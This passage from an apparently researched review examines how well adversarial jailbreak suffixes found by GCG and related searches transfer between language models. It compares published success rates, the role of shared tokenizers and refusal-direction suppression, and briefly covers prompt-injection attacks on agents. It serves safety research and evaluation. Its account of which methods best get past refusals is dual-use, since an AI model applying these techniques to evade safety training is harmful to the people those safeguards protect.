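Meade and colleagues say their results do not contradict the 2023 ones. They repeated part of the earlier work with the original 388 requests and a simple rule for judging answers, and got similar rates on the four open models they checked, though higher on two of them. Their rates differed from the 2023 ones when they changed the method.

How successes were counted explains a large part of the difference. In the 2023 figures, a single suffix raised the success rate over the no-suffix baseline by 33 to 46 points on GPT-3.5 and 21 to 27 points on GPT-4, compared with headline rates of 86.6% and 46.9%. The Vicuna figures in these ranges are still slightly high because they come from the better of two suffixes.

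The replication shows how much higher the success rate can be when only the best suffix is counted. Meade and colleagues searched for three suffixes on Llama 2 7B Chat and tried them on 100 new requests to the same model. The best one worked on 59.7% of the requests, and the three averaged 38.0%. On Vicuna 7B, the best reached 93.3% and the average was 75.8%.

The ways of judging success also differ. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the request, and wrote that deciding this may take human judgement. Meade and colleagues describe the measure as a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", with any answer that contains none of them counted as a success.

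A phrase list can count harmless answers as successful attacks and harmful answers as refusals. When asked for help with shoplifting, Starling 7B beta gave advice on avoiding theft, which is harmless but does not look like a refusal. GPT-4's requests for clarification could also be counted as successes. A harmful answer that mentions that the act is illegal counts as a refusal because "illegal" is on the list. The balance of these errors may also differ between target models.

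The rest of the difference comes from the choice of target models. The 2023 tests did not include Gemma or Starling, and the 2024 study gave little weight to commercial models. The results appear to conflict only for Llama 2 7B Chat. Zou and colleagues list it among the models that their suffixes broke, while the 2024 study measured a gain of zero. But the 2023 paper reports the best of three suffixes for each open model, so even a low success rate for one suffix would support its claim. Both results could then be correct if the nine suffixes in the 2024 study were weaker.

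An attacker can try four suffixes almost as easily as one, so a best-of-four rate fairly describes the risk. Testing one suffix at a time and subtracting the baseline is a better way to find out whether two models share a weakness.

### Results since 2025

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, ran a slightly improved GCG three times on Llama 3 8B and three times on Llama 2 7B. They tested the resulting suffixes on 200 requests and used a purpose-built classifier to judge the responses. The average transfer rate across seven target models was 18.4% for suffixes from Llama 3 and 20.5% for those from Llama 2.

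These averages combine very different results for different targets. Strings from Llama 3 worked on 0.3% of requests for Gemma 7B, 2.2% for Llama 2, 31.5% for Qwen2 7B and 46.8% for GPT-3.5, but only 5.8% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer, so differences in tokenization can't explain the 41-point gap between them.

Repeated runs of the same search also gave very different results. On Llama 3 itself, the mean success rate was 31.5% with a standard deviation of 27.6 points, and on GPT-3.5 the standard deviation was 17.9 points. A study that tests a single suffix could therefore easily report a result far from the average. Yang and colleagues also modified the search to write the desired opening into the prompt and relax the loss. This raised the average transfer rate to about 50% from either source model, but the rate on GPT-4 stayed below 17%.

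*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite order, with GPT-4 slightly more vulnerable than GPT-3.5. Suffixes developed on Llama 2 worked on 17.0% of requests for GPT-4 and 15.5% for GPT-3.5, but only 9.0% for Llama 2 itself. The paper presents this as a sign of weaknesses shared across architectures. That may be right, but part of GPT-4's 17.0% could be requests it would have answered without a suffix. In the 2023 test, which used different requests, GPT-4 answered 8.0% of harmful requests without one.

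In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) report results for the most complete set of source and target models. They used five chat models of about 7 billion parameters: DeepSeek LLM, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They ran GCG on each model for 100 harmful requests, then tried the suffixes on the other four. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success, which is much stricter than the minimum score of 3 in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

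With the suffix in its usual place at the end of the request, the average rate over the 20 pairs of different models is 14.7%. In this grid, the rate varies more by target than by source. The averages by target are 0% for Llama 2, 1.5% for Qwen 2.5, 15% for DeepSeek, 21% for Vicuna and 36% for Mistral. The averages by source range from 8% for suffixes found on Mistral to 23% for those found on Llama 2.

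The study focused on the position of the adversarial tokens. The researchers also tried each finished suffix at the front of the request and counted a success if it worked in either place. This extra attempt raised the average success rate over the 20 pairs to 25.9%. Most of the increase came from Vicuna, where the rate for suffixes from Llama 2 rose from 24% to 73%.

However, the Vicuna results may be weak evidence of transfer. Strings designed to go in front of a request worked on 48% to 54% of requests to Vicuna, whichever of the other four models they came from. Rates this similar suggest that almost any odd string in front of a request may get Vicuna to comply. Eddoubi and colleagues don't report a test with random strings, which could have settled the point, or a success rate for requests with no string added.

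Much of the apparent transfer to Mistral also seems to reflect how easy the model is to break. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, tested suffixes taken from very short GCG searches on an undefended Mistral 7B. After ten steps, the suffixes worked on 30% of requests they had not been made for. In the grid, suffixes from other models worked on Mistral 33% to 44% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests.

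Llama 2 was both the best source in the grid and the hardest target. Its suffixes worked on 44% of requests to Mistral and 20% of requests to DeepSeek. No suffix from another model worked on Llama 2. Ball and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which they consider more thoroughly safety-trained, worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2.

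They had generated 10,000 suffixes on each model, 100 for each of 100 requests, and took the suffixes for the cross-model test from these. They report the results as a grid of successes and failures, not as a rate. Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 was so rare that they could not link it statistically to any property of the suffixes or requests. Tokenizer differences are unlikely to explain why it was so rare, since Nurlanov and colleagues found that the Llama 3 and Qwen tokenizers split suffixes almost identically.

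The judge in this study was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and a research assistant agreed with its labels on 98.65% of 2,000 answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found far worse results for automated judges. But the research assistant was checking labels the judge had already assigned, which may produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

*Snare* also suggests that a Llama model is a good source, because suffixes found on Llama 3 8B transferred better to other architectures than those from the other two open models it used for searches. The paper also tested transfer between ordinary models and copies with its proposed defence, a small set of extra weights meant to disrupt suffix searches. Almost nothing transferred in either direction, even though each pair shared a tokenizer and nearly all its weights. Extra weights added for other purposes might reduce transfer less.

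The table shows rates from four of these studies. "Tries" is the number of answers generated per request, and an attack counts as a success if any of them is harmful.

| Study | Source | Target | Same tokenizer? | Judge | Tries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | No | Human judgement or refusal phrases | 1 (better of two suffixes) | 34.3% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | GPT-3.5 | No | As above | 4 | 86.6% |
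| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna | GPT-4 | No | As above | 1 (better of two suffixes) | 34.5% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | GPT-4 | No | As above | 4 | 46.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | Claude 1 | No | As above | 4 | 47.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | Claude 2 | No | As above | 4 | 2.1% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | PaLM 2 | No | As above | Up to 32 | 66.0% |
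| Meade and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | Llama 2 7B Chat | Yes | Llama Guard | 1 | No gain over baseline |
| Meade and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | Gemma 7B | No | Llama Guard | 1 | No gain over baseline |
| Meade and colleagues | Vicuna, Guanaco | Starling 7B beta | No | Llama Guard | 1 | No gain over baseline |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | No, but nearly identical splits | HarmBench classifier | 1 | 46.8% |
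| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | No, but nearly identical splits | HarmBench classifier | 1 | 5.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Yes | HarmBench classifier | 1 | 18.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B | No | HarmBench classifier | 1 | 25.3% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Yes | GPT-4, top score only | 1 | 24% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Yes | GPT-4, top score only | 2 | 73% |
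| Eddoubi and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Yes | GPT-4, top score only | 2 | 0% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | No | GPT-4, top score only | 1 | 44% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | No | GPT-4, top score only | 1 | 4% |

Pairs with a shared tokenizer range from 0% to 73%, though none of these studies set out to isolate the tokenizer's effect.

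### From one try to a hundred

Some recent methods produce suffixes in bulk. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on suffixes found on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which then produces new ones without a fresh search. With 100 tries per request, it succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. A version of an earlier generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, that used additional searches on Vicuna and Guanaco reached 22% on GPT-4o with the same number of tries.

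If every try had the same independent chance of success, a 99% success rate over 100 tries would correspond to about 4.5% per try, and a 22% rate to about 0.25%. These values are only illustrations, because some requests are easier than others, so real tries are not independent. But they show that a generator whose suffixes nearly always fail can still have an almost perfect score. Chouldechova and colleagues found that repetition alone can produce successes, so a control with the same number of tries and no suffix is also important.

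The average success rate of unselected suffixes can be very low even on the model used to find them. Ball and colleagues used ordinary GCG to find 100 suffixes for each of 20 requests on Llama 3.2, then tried every suffix on all 20 requests. Only 552 of the 40,000 combinations worked, or 1.4%. Reporting only the best of the 2,000 suffixes would give a much higher rate from the same data.

### Newer commercial models

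Most of the high success rates on commercial models are for GPT-3.5. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved search method, which found a suffix on Vicuna 7B that worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test included the 25 requests used for the search. Success rates on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash were higher than those of earlier methods but still low.

*SlotGCG* (2026) reports that strings found on Vicuna 7B transfer effectively to models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at rates comparable to or above those reported for GCG. This is a broad claim, since the best-of-several GCG rates from 2023 ranged from 2.1% to 86.6%. The strings also differ from ordinary suffixes because the method inserts adversarial tokens at chosen positions in the request instead of adding them all at the end, and the results on token position show how much placement can matter.

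Evidence on GPT-5 comes from prompt injection, a related attack in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG to prompt injection. A program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email, so their test needs no judge of harmfulness. They discarded candidate strings whose tokens changed when decoded to text and encoded again.

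GCG succeeded in 24.1% of cases on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but attacks found on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Another injection method, in which a language model rewrites the injected text based on GPT-5's responses, succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time, and about 30% of the time when it had four attempts. These results are only indirect evidence about jailbreak suffixes, because an injection has to make the agent perform a specific action.

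No public study appears to give transfer rates for adversarial suffixes on the leading models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A low rate on one of them would be hard to interpret anyway. Meade and colleagues played down their own results on commercial models because a company may have patched its model against known suffixes or may filter inputs and outputs. If a filter blocks a suffix before it reaches the model, the failure doesn't show how the model would have responded.

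## Does sharing a tokenizer make transfer more likely?

On current evidence, a shared tokenizer makes a suffix at most slightly more likely to transfer. No published experiment isolates the tokenizer's effect, so this conclusion comes from comparing models that also differ in other ways.

### The missing experiment

A clean test would compare two groups of models, all with the same architecture, training text and refusal training. Models in the first group would differ only in their tokenizers. Models in the second would share a tokenizer and differ only in the random values from which training starts. The experimenter would search for suffixes on each model, send them as text to the other models in its group, and compare the two groups' transfer rates. Without the second group, a 30% transfer rate between models with different tokenizers wouldn't show whether the rate would have been 30%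 or 60% with a shared tokenizer.

Something close to the first group already exists. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the fourteen TokSuite models, each with about a billion parameters, using the same architecture, data sources and number of training steps. They wanted to avoid comparing released models such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3, which differ in data, training time and architecture as well as in their tokenizers.

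They used the models to study how well each tokenizer handles altered text. They took simple multiple-choice questions that most of the models answered correctly, introduced changes such as typing errors or unusual characters, and measured how much accuracy fell. The relative drop, averaged over all types of change, ranged from 17% for the most robust tokenizer to 27% for the least robust. Model size mattered less. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the drop was 26% for the models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 22% for the one with 7 billion.

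A tokenizer may therefore also affect how easily an unusual string disrupts a model's refusals. But this would make the model easier or harder to attack with suffixes from any source model, whether or not the two models share a tokenizer.

TokSuite's models only continue text and have had no refusal training, so they have no refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. Altıntaş and colleagues leave tests of instruction-following to future work. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) is larger, with 123 models and 54 tokenizers, and measures how well the models predict text in 31 languages. Its main comparison keeps the architecture, training text and token budget fixed. Tokenizer choice affected every language, especially those with little training data, so the effect is probably smaller for English, the language of most suffix tests. *No Single Tokenizer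 Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using two families of smaller models with different tokenizers. Both studies measure ordinary performance, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of jailbreak transfer on a set of models like these.

An experimenter could turn TokSuite into such a test by giving all fourteen models the same refusal training. The models are not perfectly matched, because they were trained on the same number of tokens and some tokenizers pack more text into each token. The model with a byte-level tokenizer was trained on about 100 GB of text, and the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer on 471 GB. As a check, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text, and the differences in robustness remained. The fourteen models also share starting embeddings, which may make suffixes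 transfer more easily between them than between models from separate companies.

TokSuite would offer a sharper contrast than commercial models do. The six tokenizers that Nurlanov and colleagues compared agree on about four-fifths of the tokens in a suffix, so most comparisons between existing chatbots contrast identical splits with fairly similar ones. A byte-level tokenizer, by contrast, would split an English suffix into single characters.

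### Shared tokenizers without transfer, and the reverse

Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence must come from existing models that share a tokenizer. Meade and colleagues found transfer failures from Vicuna to Llama 2 and between the two sizes of Llama 2, and these models all share a tokenizer. Searching for suffixes on both Llama 2 models at once hardly helped, since two of the three suffixes drew no harmful answers from either model.

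Some suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked on MPT-7B-Chat, which has a different tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues note that MPT-7B-8k, a model from the same series, reuses the tokenizer of EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, while Vicuna's comes from Llama.

A shared tokenizer is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. It could still make transfer more likely, but we can't tell from these cases because the targets differ so much in how hard they are to break. A fairer comparison keeps the target fixed and varies the source.

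### Twenty pairs of open models

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) provide the data for such a comparison in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. They used GCG to find 50 suffixes on each of five open models, one for each of 50 harmful requests. They tried every suffix on all 50 requests and all five models, using Llama Guard 2 as the judge. For each pair of source and target models, they reported the success rate of the best suffix.

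Three column headings in the paper's grid seem to be in the wrong order. The grid agrees with the paper's text and other results only if those columns are for Mistral 0.2, Vicuna 1.5 and Mistral 0.1, in that order. The table below corrects the headings and leaves out each model's result on its own suffixes. An asterisk marks pairs with the same tokenizer.

| Source | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Vicuna 1.5 | Mistral 0.1 | Mistral 0.2 |
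|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | – | 0% | 56%* | 80% | 34% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | – | 84% | 94% | 26% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 2%* | 2% | – | 80% | 42% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 4% | 0% | 94% | – | 82%* |
| Mistral 0.2 | 2% | 2% | 92% | 92%* | – |

Vicuna 1.5 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 and keeps its tokenizer. The two Mistral models share a tokenizer that Mistral trained itself. It has 32,000 tokens, the same number as Llama 2's, but the vocabularies differ.

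Llama 2's suffixes worked better on Mistral 0.1 than on Vicuna, even though only Vicuna shares Llama 2's tokenizer. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 workshop version of the paper, reports success rates of 86% on Mistral and 56% on Vicuna. Huang and colleagues also tried the best Llama 2 suffixes on 50 requests from another dataset, and they succeeded 84% of the time on Mistral 0.1 and 48% on Vicuna. The system prompts don't explain the gap, since Mistral 0.1 was instructed to avoid harmful content and Vicuna was only instructed to be helpful and polite.

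Llama 2's suffixes, however, reached only 34% on Mistral 0.2, making it a harder target than Vicuna. The other Mistral model splits text identically but is an easier target for these suffixes than Vicuna.

Across the whole grid, the average rate is higher for pairs that share a tokenizer, but most of the gap comes from one target model, Llama 3. The average is 58% over the four pairs with the same tokenizer and 40% over the other sixteen. Four of those sixteen pairs have Llama 3 as the target. It resisted almost every suffix and shares a tokenizer with none of the other models, so it lowers only the second average. Without those four pairs, the second average is 53%, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to 5.

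The remaining gap depends on one pair, as a comparison within each target shows:

| Target | Rate from the source with the same tokenizer | Average rate from the three other sources | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 56% | 90% | −34 |
| Mistral 0.1 | 92% | 85% | +7 |
| Mistral 0.2 | 82% | 34% | +48 |

Mistral 0.2 is much more vulnerable to suffixes from Mistral 0.1 than to any from outside the family. A shared tokenizer could be part of the reason, but the same company made both models and probably trained them in similar ways. The pattern is reversed for Vicuna and Llama 2, which are also closely related.

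Picking the best of 50 suffixes separately for each target inflates all these rates, perhaps unevenly. Huang and colleagues also report how often each suffix worked on just the request used to find it, which doesn't involve picking the best suffix. With Llama 3 again excluded as a target, that rate averages 23% for pairs with the same tokenizer and 20% for the others. With four pairs in one group and twelve in the other, a three-point difference is no evidence of an effect.

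Transfer also depends heavily on its direction. Llama 2's best suffix worked on 56% of requests to Vicuna, but Vicuna's best worked on only 2% of requests to Llama 2. The two models share a tokenizer in both directions, so sharing one can't explain the difference. The asymmetry that Ball and colleagues found between Llama 3.2 and Qwen also suggests that direction matters.

### Changing the objective and keeping the tokenizer

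Huang and colleagues also changed the search objective. Their method, IRIS, still tries to make the model begin a chosen answer, but it also suppresses the source model's activity along its refusal direction. This direction is the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests. They ran the search on Llama 3 with and without this change, so the source and target tokenizers were the same in both versions of the search.

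| Target | GCG | GCG with IRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 8% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 12% | 82% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 44% | 90% |
| Mistral 0.2 | 8% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% |

The figures for the open models again count each suffix only on the request it was optimized for. The figures for the GPT models are for the best suffix, chosen on one set of 50 requests and tested on another. On most targets, the new objective added far more than the few points a shared tokenizer might add.

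GPT-4o has a newer tokenizer than GPT-4, whose vocabulary is entirely contained in Llama 3's. If splitting text into similar tokens helps, attacks developed on Llama 3 should transfer better to GPT-4 than to GPT-4o. With IRIS and GCG they did, at rates of 30% for GPT-4 and 22% for GPT-4o. But when Huang and colleagues combined IRIS with AutoDAN, a search that starts from a handwritten prompt, the rates were 52% for GPT-4 and 76% for GPT-4o. These prompts are longer and more like ordinary text than GCG's suffixes, so tokenization may affect them less.

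GPT-3.5 has the same tokenizer as GPT-4, and suffixes from Llama 3 had no special advantage against it either. In the first set of requests, the best plain GCG suffixes from Llama 3 and Llama 2 both reached 50% on GPT-3.5, compared with 54% for Vicuna's, 58% for Mistral 0.2's and 92% for Mistral 0.1's. The two Mistral models differed by 34 points even though they have the same tokenizer.

### Which sources work on commercial models?

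Nurlanov and colleagues ran a similar test with RAILS, their gradient-free search, using one or more source models at a time. They targeted the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. They sent each target up to 20 suffixes per request, so the results measure how often at least one worked.

The reported percentages all match whole numbers of successes out of 41 requests, which the table gives first:

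| Source models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 21 (51.2%) | 4 (9.8%) | 2 (4.9%) |
| Llama 2 | 28 (68.3%) | 6 (14.6%) | 13 (31.7%) |
| Qwen | 29 (70.7%) | 4 (9.8%) | 9 (22.0%) |
| Llama 3 | 21 (51.2%) | 6 (14.6%) | 9 (22.0%) |
| Llama 2, Vicuna | 29 (70.7%) | 5 (12.2%) | 14 (34.1%) |
| Vicuna, Qwen | 32 (78.0%) | 5 (12.2%) | 14 (34.1%) |
| Llama 2, Qwen | 32 (78.0%) | 6 (14.6%) | 19 (46.3%) |
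| Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 34 (82.9%) | 5 (12.2%) | 21 (51.2%) |
| Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 25 (61.0%) | 9 (22.0%) | 17 (41.5%) |

Of the four single sources, Qwen and Llama 3 split these suffixes almost exactly as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do, while Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer that agrees with the GPT tokenizer on roughly four-fifths of the tokens. If matching splits helped transfer, suffixes from Qwen and Llama 3 should transfer to the GPT models better than those from Llama 2 and Vicuna.

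The two pairs of models had nearly the same success rates. On GPT-3.5, Qwen and Llama 3 together succeeded on 50 of 82 requests, and Llama 2 and Vicuna on 49. On GPT-4, each pair succeeded on 10 of 82. This is probably the most direct evidence available, but the samples are small. For GPT-3.5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 15 percentage points either way, and the real uncertainty is larger because each side of the comparison has only two models. A moderate benefit from matching token splits could have gone undetected.

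The models within each pair differ more from each other than the pairs do. Llama 3's suffixes succeeded 21 times on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2's succeeded 28 times, a difference that could be due to chance. On Gemini, Vicuna's suffixes succeeded on 2 requests and Llama 2's on 13, although Vicuna and Llama 2 have the same tokenizer. If the two were equally good sources of suffixes, a gap this large would appear in about 0.3% of such tests.

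### Does searching across tokenizers help?

Nurlanov and colleagues argue that searching on models with different tokenizers is "the key driver of transferability". As evidence, they say that adding Llama 3 to the source models raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. In their detailed results, however, Llama 3 replaced Llama 2 in a set that already contained Vicuna and Qwen. Llama 3 and Qwen split these suffixes almost identically, so the swap barely changed the range of splits under which a suffix had to work. The swap also reduced successes from 34 to 25 on GPT-3.5 and from 21 to 17 on Gemini.

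The rise on GPT-4 is from 5 successes to 9. Treating the two results as independent samples of 41 requests gives

difference = 9/41 − 5/41 = 0.098

standard error = √[ (0.122 × 0.878 + 0.220 × 0.780) / 41 ] = 0.082

95% interval = 0.098 ± 1.96 × 0.082 = −0.06 to 0.26

The true change could be anywhere from a 6-point fall to a 26-point rise. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about a 38% chance of a difference at least this large if the two source sets were equally good.

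Both sets were presumably tested on the same 41 requests, so a paired test could be more sensitive. Its result would depend on the individual outcomes, but even the most favourable case would miss the usual 5% threshold. In that case, the new set would have succeeded on the same five requests as the earlier set and on four more. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The fall on GPT-3.5 is better supported, with a probability of about 5% on Fisher's test.

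Nurlanov and colleagues' headline transfer rates also come from two different source sets. The set with Llama 2 reached 82.9% on GPT-3.5 and 51.2% on Gemini, compared with 53.5% and 12.5% for GCG. The set with Llama 3 reached 22.0% on GPT-4, compared with 19.5% for GCG. The set with Llama 2 reached only 12.2% on GPT-4, below GCG's rate. A RAILS search on Llama 2 alone, with a single tokenizer, achieved about half of the method's advantage over GCG on GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

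Comparing pairs of source models gives the claim some support. Llama 2 with Vicuna uses one tokenizer, and Vicuna with Qwen uses two. The two pairs tie on GPT-4 and Gemini, and the second is ahead by three requests on GPT-3.5. But Vicuna with Qwen started from weaker single sources, so it is fairer to measure how much each pair improves on its better member. The table adds up the successes on all three targets, taking the better member separately for each target:

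| Pair | Tokenizers | Better member | Pair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Vicuna | 1 | 47 of 123 | 48 of 123 | +1 |
| Vicuna, Qwen | 2 | 42 of 123 | 51 of 123 | +9 |
| Llama 2, Qwen | 2 | 48 of 123 | 57 of 123 | +9 |

Combining models with different tokenizers helped more, mostly on Gemini, but the tokenizers may not be the reason. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, while Qwen is a separate model trained on other data. A suffix that works on both Llama 2 and Qwen has to exploit something that two independently trained networks have in common, and that alone could make it more likely to work on a third. The gains are also small enough that chance could account for much of them.

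Llama 3 and Qwen would be a useful pair to test because they come from different companies but split suffixes almost identically. A large gain from combining them would suggest that differences between networks matter more than differences between tokenizers. Nurlanov and colleagues used these two together only in a set that also included Vicuna.

Another of their findings could point to a role for the tokenizer. Longer suffixes worked better on the source model, but shorter ones transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. They suggest that a long suffix may fit the source model's attention patterns or the quirks of its tokenizer too closely. A long suffix has more places where another tokenizer can split it differently, but it also has more tokens whose effect depends on the source network. Separating the two explanations would require a test on targets that use the source model's tokenizer.

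All these commercial results concern models from 2023 and 2024, but the same kind of experiment would work for a larger test on newer models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12.2% to 22.0% at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study would need about 230 requests for each source set. It would also need to repeat each search several times to account for variation between runs.

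## What else decides whether a suffix carries over?

Sharing a tokenizer makes little measurable difference to transfer, so most of the variation must come from the networks, the suffixes and the requests. Researchers' explanations overlap. For example, a readable instruction in a suffix may be what changes a model's internal activity.

### What a working suffix does inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Ball and colleagues study the activation at the end of the user's message, when the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. From this activation they calculate the refusal direction, *v*:

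*v* = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Earlier research found that adding *v* to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. Every layer has its own refusal direction, and Ball and colleagues use the one that changes the model's behaviour most.

Let *a* be the activation for a request alone and *a*′ the activation for the same request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues then define three quantities:

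- Refusal connectivity is *a* · *v*, which measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is *a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v*, the amount by which the suffix reduces that value.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of *a*′ − *a* that lies at right angles to *v*. It measures how far the suffix moves the activation without bringing it closer to refusal or further away.

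To see the difference between push and shift, suppose each activation is just two numbers. Harmful requests average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1), so *v* is (3, 4). An attacker tries two suffixes on a harmful request whose activation is (5, 5).

| Input | Activation | Dot product with *v* | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (5, 5) | 35 | – | – |
| Request with suffix P | (4, 2) | 20 | 15 | 1 |
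| Request with suffix Q | (6.8, 2.4) | 30 | 5 | 3 |

Both suffixes move the activation by the same distance, about 3.2. Suffix P moves it mostly back towards the harmless requests, while suffix Q moves it mostly sideways. If a suffix works by moving the activation away from refusal, P should succeed more often.

Ball and colleagues tested this on the 10,000 suffixes they had found on each of four models. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gives 990,000 trials per model. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success change with each quantity, allowing for differences in how easy requests are to break and how strong suffixes are. In the table, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 if the coefficient is 1, and by about 20 if it is 3. "Alone" means that the regression contained only that quantity,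 and "jointly" that it contained all three. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Refusal connectivity, jointly | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, jointly | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
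| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, jointly | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the only quantity with a large positive effect on every model in both kinds of regression. How much it changes the success rate depends on how easy the model is to break. For a typical request and suffix on Qwen, the joint coefficients imply that increasing push by one standard deviation raises the chance of success from about 3% to 39%. On Llama 2, the same increase multiplies the odds by even more but raises the chance only from 0.06% to about 2%.

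The effect of orthogonal shift is less clear. On Llama 2, its coefficient is 2.54 when it is the only predictor but slightly negative in the joint regression. This is probably because suffixes that cause a large orthogonal shift also tend to push the activation away from refusal, and that push accounts for most of their success.

Refusal connectivity matters most on Vicuna, where requests vary widely in how strongly they activate the refusal direction. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and a suffix sometimes failed on the request it was made for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over from one to the other.

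Nurlanov and colleagues also found that their suffixes transferred to GPT-4 more often for requests about cybercrime and intrusion than for requests about harassment. They suggest that safety training suppresses toxic language better than it filters technical requests. But whichever source models they used, GPT-4 answered at most 9 of their 41 requests, so the comparison is based on very few successes.

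The regressions show that successful suffixes move activations away from refusal, but they don't explain why. A model about to comply will probably have an activation further from refusal whatever the cause. To test whether this push itself helps, Ball and colleagues changed the GCG loss to favour suffixes with a larger push on Llama 3.2. With the best of six weightings, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000, or from 1.4% to 2.1%, but with too much weight on the push they fell below 552. Favouring orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000 at best. The researchers also had Vicuna reword the requests. Wordings that activated the refusal direction less were slightly easier to break, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

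These gains are small, and choosing the best of six weightings slightly overstates them. They also concern new requests to the same model. Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence across models. Their search suppresses the refusal direction on Llama 3, and it greatly improved transfer to most other models.

### Tokenizers in the regression

Ball and colleagues did not test tokenizer difference as a factor. Most of their analysis covers one model at a time, so there is no tokenizer difference to measure. Their only cross-model pair is Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, whose families have tokenizers that split suffixes almost identically.

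For suffixes taken from Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen, the joint regression gives coefficients of 1.34 for push, −1.26 for refusal connectivity and 0.53 for orthogonal shift, all statistically significant. The pattern resembles the one for Qwen's own suffixes. Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 was too rare for any factor to be significant.

Adding a measure of tokenizer difference to this regression might not show whether the tokenizer matters. If the target's tokenizer splits a suffix in a way that spoils it, the suffix will probably produce less push on the target. Because the regression already includes that push, it could then show no separate effect of the tokenizer, even though the tokenizer had caused the failure. A better test would first check whether suffixes that split differently on the target produce less push there.

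### Why text carries over when internal vectors do not

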